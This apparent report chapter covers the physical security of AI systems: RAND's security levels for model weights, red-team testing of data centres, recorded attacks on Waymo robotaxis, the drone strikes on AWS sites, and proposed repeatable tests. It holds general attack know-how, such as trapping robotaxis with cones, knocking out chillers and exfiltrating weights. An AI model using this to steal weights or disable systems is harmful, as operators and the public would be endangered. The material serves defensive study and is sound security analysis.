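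Developers often rent computers in a cloud company's data centre, where they may not have the right to send in a tester and may have to rely on the company's audit reports. An auditor might check that the site cancelled the badges of people who left, or that cameras recorded a sample of visits. These checks can confirm that people followed a procedure without testing whether it would stop someone who set out to defeat it.

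### Five levels of security for model weights

Before a red team can test a site, the owner has to decide which attackers the site should withstand. Discussions of AI security often use a scale from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the American research institute RAND by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues. It defines five security levels, each matched to a more capable attacker than the last. The last column of the table below is an inference about what a physical test would have to imitate, and isn't part of RAND's scale.

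| Level | Attacker the site should withstand | What a matching physical test might involve |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Someone who tries doors and follows employees inside |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for an easy target | A prepared visitor with a cover story and common tools |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | A technician with a valid badge, or a team that has studied the site |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state agencies | A long operation that includes the site's suppliers and contractors |
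| SL5 | The same agencies' top-priority operations | Everything above, with almost unlimited time and money |

Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary of the report by one co-author's company, counts 38 distinct ways to attack. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the report sorts these into categories, one of which is unauthorised physical access. The report's general advice is to keep weights on a small number of closely monitored systems, let fewer people reach them, run programmes against insider threats, and hire outside red teams that imitate realistic attackers.

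To defend against stronger attackers, the report also recommends physical limits on how fast data can leave the networks that hold weights. At one megabyte per second, a terabyte of weights would take more than 11 days to copy out, which gives defenders time to notice. The limit doesn't stop someone from carrying a drive out of the building. As developers get better at blocking theft over the network, physical theft becomes relatively more attractive, and physical tests become more important.

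The levels rest on expert judgement. Nevo and colleagues estimated how feasible each attack would be for each class of attacker, and Irregular describes the benchmarks for the levels as preliminary. No one appears to have published a test in which a red team with the resources of a criminal gang attacked several SL3 sites and failed, so "SL3" is best read as a claim about what a site was designed to withstand.

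*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), one of two later documents that develop the scale, turns the top level into a first version of a standard for AI data centres. The standard is meant to give a site a plausible chance of defeating the world's most capable agencies, even when the site is their top priority. A red team could test some of its requirements one by one, but no commercial tester could fully imitate such an attacker.

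RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the approach to the methods and know-how behind AI models. It identifies 44 ways to attack in nine categories and proposes five levels of its own. These levels too come from experts and existing literature, and RAND presents the framework as descriptive, not as a set of requirements. Unlike a set of weights, an idea can leak through a short conversation or a glance at a screen, so a visitor who never gets near a server could cause a serious loss. A tester who reaches only a meeting room may therefore have found an important weakness.

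### What laws and developers promise

The EU's AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to protect the models and their physical infrastructure. Companies can use a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 to show that they comply. Under the security part of the code, they should restrict access to data centres and other sensitive workplaces to people who need to be there, and regularly inspect these sites for unauthorised people and devices. The code also calls for outside security reviews and red-teaming where the risks require them.

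An inspection for planted devices is close to a physical test, but if it finds nothing, either the site is clean or the search was poor. A red team could test the search by hiding a harmless device beforehand. The code leaves such choices to the company and sets no pass mark for a break-in test.

In the United States, section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 requires the Defense Department to develop a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards for the AI it buys. The framework is meant to address insiders, tampering and theft, with the strictest requirements for the most capable systems. The Department can then apply it through its contracts. The section could lead to mandatory break-in tests for contractors, but it doesn't require them itself.

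Developers' own safety frameworks generally say more about how much protection they intend than about physical tests. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework refers to RAND's security levels in recommending how well to protect models with particular dangerous capabilities. Anthropic said in 2025 that it would sweep its offices for hidden devices, and that year's versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy called for independent testing by expert red-teamers. From May 2025, however, the relevant security standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, who could include a technician with a valid badge and a device for recording memory traffic.

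System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, mostly describe how the model behaves and include little about the buildings that house it. No leading developer appears to have published the results of a physical penetration test, with the number of attempts and how far the testers got. Companies may well run such tests privately, but customers can't tell whether a site's security has withstood a red team or has never been tested.

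A company's claim about physical security might mean that it has a written rule, that an auditor has checked whether staff follow the rule, or that a tester has acted as an attacker and tried to get around it. Suppose the rule is that two employees must be present when anyone opens a rack. If an auditor finds two signatures in the log for every visit, that is some evidence that staff follow the rule, but a tester might still find that the second person usually signs from a desk in another room.

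### How much should stay secret?

The case for keeping red-team findings secret is strongest when the owner can't fix a weakness quickly. A data centre can replace a faulty lock within days, but Sinha, Grimes and Lucassen argue in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) that AI systems often contain flaws that no patch can remove, which changes when and how a red team should disclose them. If SABER's team finds a cheap pattern that blinds a drone already in service, publishing it could endanger soldiers for as long as it takes to retrain the model or add another sensor.

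Even a general admission of weakness can do harm. RAND's *Implications for strategic stability of attacks on military AI systems*, a study for the British Foreign Office, examined five scenarios and concluded that the perceived vulnerability of military AI undermines a country's credibility with enemies and allies. It still recommends sharing more information about threats and incidents with allies, apparently because keeping secrets from them does more harm than good. The same reasoning applies to a company and its regulator.

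Secrecy also protects owners from embarrassment. A developer that hires the testers, sets the scope and decides what to publish can repeat a failed test until it passes, then announce only the pass. Outsiders then know no more than owners of the unnamed car in the traffic-sign study. DARPA has a better incentive while SABER runs, because its contractors look good when their attacks succeed. The services that buy the vehicles may be less eager to see those attacks succeed.

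A developer could let outsiders check its security testing without revealing how to break in. It could state who carried out the test, which attacker they imitated, which sites were in scope, how many attempts they made, how far they got, and whether a retest confirmed the repairs. These details would be of little help to an intruder. A regulator or an independent reviewer with clearance could read the full report and check whether the public summary is fair.

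For SABER, DARPA could publish how much the vehicles slowed and how many drone missions failed, along with the number of runs and the level of access, while keeping the patterns and the weak sensors secret. An enemy could learn from those figures that attacks can work, but published research on civilian vehicles already suggests this. The figures would also be the first public indication of how far laboratory success rates carry over to military systems.

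## Recorded attacks on AI systems in service

People attack robotaxis on public streets, usually in view of the car's own cameras, whereas military red-team results may stay secret. Much of the public record concerns Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet.

### Cones, knives and fire

In 2023, traffic-safety activists in San Francisco disabled many robotaxis by putting traffic cones on their hoods. KQED's *Suspect in 17 Waymo Tire-Slashings Was Caught by Robotaxis' Cameras, Investigators Say* describes this protest as "largely non-destructive". In February 2024, a crowd in the city's Chinatown destroyed a Waymo by breaking its windows and setting off fireworks inside, according to Fortune (2024). That June, someone slashed the tyres of 20 Waymos in three days. Prosecutors charged a woman with 17 felony counts of vandalism, and KQED reports that she pleaded not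 guilty.

During the June 2025 protests over immigration raids in Los Angeles, people smashed or burned at least five Waymos, and the company paused its service in the city, according to the car website Carscoops. Fortune (2025) notes that people also vandalised rental scooters. In *Waymo Robotaxis Torched in LA Protests*, Ticong quotes a Waymo spokesperson who had "no reason to believe" that anyone had singled out its cars. The fires are therefore weak evidence of hostility to AI, especially since an empty car is easy to burn whether or not AI drives it.

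Some attackers target the sensors. The San Francisco District Attorney's *Man Charged in Connection with Multiple Vandalism Incidents of Waymo Vehicles* (2025) alleges that one man put a cone over a car's sensors and damaged another car's top sensor a few weeks later. The Los Angeles Times' *Shirtless man arrested after police say he climbed, vandalized a Waymo* (2026) describes a video of a man on the roof of a stopped car, pulling pieces off its LiDAR.

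No operator or regulator appears to publish a running count of such attacks, so the table compares five episodes with the distance Waymo's driverless cars drove in California in the same months. The distances come from Platform Aeronaut, an unofficial compilation of state filings.

| Episode | Robotaxis attacked | Miles in California | Attacks per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinatown fire, February 2024 | 1 | 0.41 million | 2.4 |
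| Tyre slashings, June 2024 | 20 | 1.12 million | 17.9 |
| Los Angeles protests, June 2025 | At least 5 | 3.57 million | At least 1.4 |
| Four alleged attacks by one man, July–August 2025 | 4 | 10.4 million | 0.4 |
| Attack on a car with a passenger, May 2026 | 1 | At least 9.70 million | 0.1 |

The decline in the last column doesn't establish that attacks became rarer, because each row counts one episode and leaves out every other attack in those months, while the mileage grew more than twentyfold. The table does show how much the rate depends on individuals. The highest rate comes from three days of tyre slashing, so an operator who predicted vandalism from mileage alone would probably do badly.

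Damage to vehicles may be a small part of the loss from an attack. Waymo's driverless trips in California fell by a third from May to June 2025, from about 876,000 to 583,000. The service pause in Los Angeles may explain part of the drop, but so could other causes or gaps in the filings.

Official reporting doesn't put malicious acts in a separate category. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) requires operators to report individual incidents, with details of any collision, citation, complaint, harassment or assault, but doesn't list vandalism separately. An attack could appear as an assault, a complaint or one of the "stoppage events", in which a car stands still when it should be moving.

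Waymo reported 219 crashes in Los Angeles County in 2025 and 186 so far in 2026 in federal crash reports, according to Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026). The Waymo had stopped in 82 of the 2026 crashes. These totals could count a driver who rammed a stopped car on purpose together with one who hit it by accident while parking. Crash rates for other operators are mostly unavailable because most companies don't disclose their mileage, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026).

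### When stopping helps the attacker

On 9 May 2026, two men attacked a Waymo car in San Francisco while a passenger sat in the front seat. According to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1599* (2026), the car stayed where it was after one of the men grabbed the bumper. As the men smashed the windows and climbed on top, the passenger asked remote staff to move the car, but they declined. Barmann (2026), in *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*, adds that the attack lasted about ten minutes and that the passenger couldn't sound the horn. Both accounts rely on the San Francisco Chronicle's interview with the passenger. The car's video could settle the details, but Waymo has refused to give it to him.

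Stopping when in doubt is usually the safer choice for a robot, but in this attack it kept the passenger within the men's reach. Driving away is also dangerous, because the car may injure someone standing around it, possibly a bystander. Remote staff could perhaps have sounded the horn, or backed the car away slowly if the road behind was clear. These modest measures don't require the software to work out who is hostile.

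Incident databases can attribute the harm from such attacks to the AI system. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, lists Waymo as the developer and operator of a system that allegedly harmed its passenger, but mentions the two attackers only in the description. OECD's *Waymo Robotaxi AI Leaves Passengers Trapped During Vehicle Attacks in San Francisco* (2026), an AI-generated entry in that intergovernmental economic organisation's incident monitor, also blames the car's "cautious programming".

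The OECD monitor's entry *Waymo Slasher Charged with 17 Counts of Robotaxi Vandalism* (2024) treats the cars as the victims. This one entry covers attacks on 20 cars, so the number of entries isn't the number of attacks. Anyone who wants to count attacks on AI systems has to read each description and decide who did what to whom.

### Thirty attacks and no charges

Waymo opened its driverless service in Denver in September 2026. Stumpf's *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* describes a man who, in the roughly three months since, has reportedly boxed in its vehicles with traffic cones and his own car and thrown eggs at them about 30 times. Attack of the Fanboy's *A man in Denver has trapped and egged Waymo cars 30 times* puts the local fleet at over 100 vehicles.

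The eggs are ordinary vandalism. The cones probably stopped the vehicles because the software recognised them and treated them as a barrier, since a van could push a traffic cone aside. In that case the sensors worked correctly, but the system treated a stranger's cones as if a road crew had placed them. This would be the same failure as with the printed notes on the table. The Denver cones would therefore be a case of manipulated surroundings, whereas a cone placed over the sensors is obstruction. The attack doesn't require a computer, and it worked repeatedly.

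The case also shows that a search limited to criminal charges can miss attacks, even when the police have photographs and video of the attacker. Waymo's investigators logged about 30 incidents and sought charges in seven, according to Jalopnik's *A Ponytailed Man In Denver Threw Eggs At Waymos*. Prosecutors concluded that criminal charges weren't appropriate because they saw no damage, though Attack of the Fanboy reports that they are still gathering evidence. Cleaning has cost about $2,000 in total, or less than $70 per attack.

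### Delivery robots and a robot in a shopping mall

Delivery robots are easier to carry off than robotaxis because they are small enough to lift into a van. The news site 404 Media reported in 2023 that Serve Robotics, which delivers meals in Los Angeles, had given police video of two men's failed attempt to steal one of its robots. One case is not enough to estimate how often this happens. That would require an operator's full count of damaged and stolen robots, divided by its number of deliveries.

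The theft of a robot would matter beyond its price because the thief could try to extract its model or keys. An operator that records a missing robot only as lost property may overlook this risk.

Some people mistreat robots for reasons other than money or protest. *Why do children abuse robots?* (Nomura, Kanda and colleagues, 2016) reports on a social robot in a shopping mall, where children blocked its path, insulted it, and sometimes kicked or punched it. Over 13 days, the researchers let children interact freely with the robot and interviewed those who seriously abused it, obtaining 23 usable interviews with children aged five to nine. Most of these children were curious about how the robot would react or enjoyed the abuse, and most thought of it as humanlike. About half believed that the robot could perceive what they were doing.

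The researchers interviewed only children who had already mistreated the robot, so the study explains motives but doesn't show what share of passing children would do the same. It suggests that making a robot seem more human may not protect it. Some of the same researchers had built a robot that predicted when abuse was likely and moved away first, which reduced abuse in a real mall. A delivery robot could use the same approach, except when it has to wait at a customer's door.

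### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

On 1 March 2026, during the war between Iran and the United States and Israel, drones hit two data centres of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, in the United Arab Emirates. A drone that came down nearby damaged a third facility, in Bahrain. *Iran’s revenge* (Chan, 2026) quotes AWS as reporting structural damage, disrupted power and, in some cases, water damage from putting out fires.

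Kahn (2026) reports in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* that the outages affected banking, payments, delivery apps and business software across the region. Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported that AWS expected recovery to be "prolonged". By late on 3 March, the company said work at the Emirati sites was progressing. It also advised customers to move their computing to other regions. Chan notes that the disruption seems to have stayed local, whereas some earlier AWS software failures caused outages worldwide.

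The motive is less certain than the damage. Iran's Fars News Agency claimed that the Bahrain facility was deliberately targeted because such centres support the enemy's military and intelligence work. AWS declined to comment on the claim, but according to AWS, Bahrain is the site that the drone missed. A near miss is compatible with deliberate targeting but is weak evidence for it, and the claim came from a party to the war after the event.

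The strikes on the computing sites are well documented, but any effects on AI systems are not. Kahn reports that the US military runs some of its computing on AWS, including Anthropic's model Claude for some intelligence work, but outsiders do not know whether the strikes affected it.

### Should a security test include the loss of a site?

A tester can't usefully imitate a drone strike. Fences, guards and cameras are meant to keep people out, and a test would show little beyond the obvious fact that a fence doesn't stop a drone. One former US official suggested to the Guardian that sites in the Middle East should have air defence, but whether to pay for it is a question more for governments and insurers than for a red team.

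An attacker can disable a data centre without destroying the building. Kahn quotes Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, who says that knocking out some of the chillers can take a data centre fully offline. Chillers and generators often stand outside the server halls, so an intruder may be able to reach them without passing the inner doors. A physical-security test can safely check whether they are reachable, for instance by having the tester leave a tag on each chiller they reach.

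Continuity planning covers what happens after the chillers stop. AWS divides each region into at least three availability zones, which are physically separate groups of data centres. If a service runs evenly across *z* zones and loses *k* of them, the rest can take over its work only if each zone was using no more than (*z* − *k*) ÷ *z* of its capacity beforehand. With three zones, the limit is 67% to survive losing one and 33% to survive losing two. Keeping two-thirds of a set of AI accelerators idle would be very expensive, so many AI services probably couldn't survive losing two zones without help from another region.

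The security team and the continuity team should plan together, because their aims conflict. A second copy of the model weights in another country lets the service restart after a strike, but it also gives thieves another place to steal them from. RAND advises keeping weights on a small number of closely monitored systems, which favors having fewer copies. If the owner consults each team separately, the backup could easily go untested for theft.

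Barmann recalls that a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 caused gridlock because Waymo robotaxis couldn't get through junctions whose traffic lights had failed. Nobody attacked the cars, but an attacker who cut the power to a few junctions might stop many of them without going near one.

### Court cases that don't quite fit

Confirmed cases of people deliberately deceiving an AI system are much harder to find than cases of burned cars, even for face recognition, where an attacker can make money. Two criminal cases nearly qualify.

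In a Shanghai case that became public in 2021, prosecutors accused two people of using stolen photographs to get past a tax service's face check and issue false invoices. The pair turned the photographs into videos of moving faces and fed them to the service through altered phones. This was a digital attack because the videos bypassed the camera.

In the United States, a New Jersey man was convicted of claiming unemployment benefits in other people's names. He used forged driving licences that carried his own photograph, sometimes in a wig, and took selfies to match. Although the wig was a physical disguise, the face check correctly matched the selfies to the licences because both showed the same man. Checking the licence photographs against the state's records might have caught him, but a better mask detector would not have.

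So neither case qualifies as a malicious presentation attack. None of the incidents in this section involved a confirmed use of an adversarial patch, a laser or a printed instruction against a working robot, and in none did someone open a machine to take its weights or signing keys. The cones are the only clear example of someone manipulating a machine's surroundings.

### Why crude attacks fill the record

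One explanation is that subtle attacks are rare. A cone is enough to stop a robotaxi, and the traffic-sign study found that published sticker attacks mostly failed on real cars. Protesters and vandals also tend to want people to see what they did, and people wouldn't notice a subtle manipulation of a sensor.

The other explanation is that subtle attacks happen but don't get recorded. For an attack to enter the record, someone has to notice that something went wrong, recognise it as deliberate, and report it. If these steps have probabilities *a*, *b* and *c*, then

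recorded incidents = attacks × *a* × *b* × *c*

For a burned car, *a* and *b* are close to 1. If owners report 90% of such cases, ten fires produce nine records. Suppose instead that a sticker makes cars misread a sign, operators notice 20% of the errors, and they suspect an attack in 5% of those. If they report about a quarter of their suspicions, roughly the share that Waymo took to the police in Denver, 400 attacks produce one record. All these numbers except the quarter are invented, but they show how two equally common kinds of attack could produce very different numbers of records.

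On 4 July 2026, an empty Waymo in San Francisco drove over a small firework in the street and caught fire, according to CBS News' *Waymo looking into vehicles driving over fireworks in San Francisco*. The damage would look the same whether someone attacked the car by throwing the firework into its path or the car failed to avoid a firework left over from a party.

Hardware attacks may leave even less to find, since a server can still pass attestation after someone has stolen its signing key. The lack of recorded cases is therefore some evidence that vandalism is rare, because vandals usually leave visible damage, but very little evidence that spying is rare, because spies try to avoid leaving visible damage.

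Laboratory research has nearly the opposite bias, because a new way to deceive a sensor makes a better paper than a crude attack such as throwing an egg. On present evidence, crude attacks are more common, but subtle ones are still worth studying because they could do more harm each time they work. A car can detect that someone has torn off its LiDAR and stop, but it may keep driving if a laser has hidden a pedestrian from the sensor.

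### Turning incidents into tests

Most of these incidents could become tests that an owner can repeat after each software update.

| Incident | Repeatable test | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Cones around a robotaxi | Place cones in fixed layouts on a closed road, some of them matching real roadworks | How long the car stays stuck, and whether it still respects the real roadworks |
| Cone or cloth over a sensor | Cover each sensor in turn, parked and at low speed | Whether the car notices, and how it stops |
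| People surround an occupied car | Have performers block the front, then both ends, with a dummy as the passenger | Time until remote staff act, time until the car leaves by a clear path, and any contact with a person |
| Theft of a delivery robot | Lift the robot into a van and drive away | Time until an alarm, and what a specialist can extract from the robot afterwards |
| Children block a robot | Have adult performers repeat recorded behaviour | Delay, damage, and whether the robot touches anyone |
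| Loss of a data centre | Switch the AI service away from one site without warning its operators | Time to restore the service, and the share of requests it can handle |
| Forged licence with a real face | Submit specially made test licences through the normal process | How many the service accepts |

The owner should test a surrounded robotaxi with both harmless and hostile crowds, because a car that always drove off would score well against attackers but could hurt somebody at a street party. The owner should not tell the remote staff which kind of crowd they are watching.

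Even a long series of runs would leave much uncertainty about injuries. By the rule of three, 60 runs with a harmless crowd and no contact would still allow a true contact rate of up to about 5%, which is far too high for cars that meet crowds every weekend. Most runs would have to be simulated, with enough on a closed road to check that the simulated car behaves like the real one.
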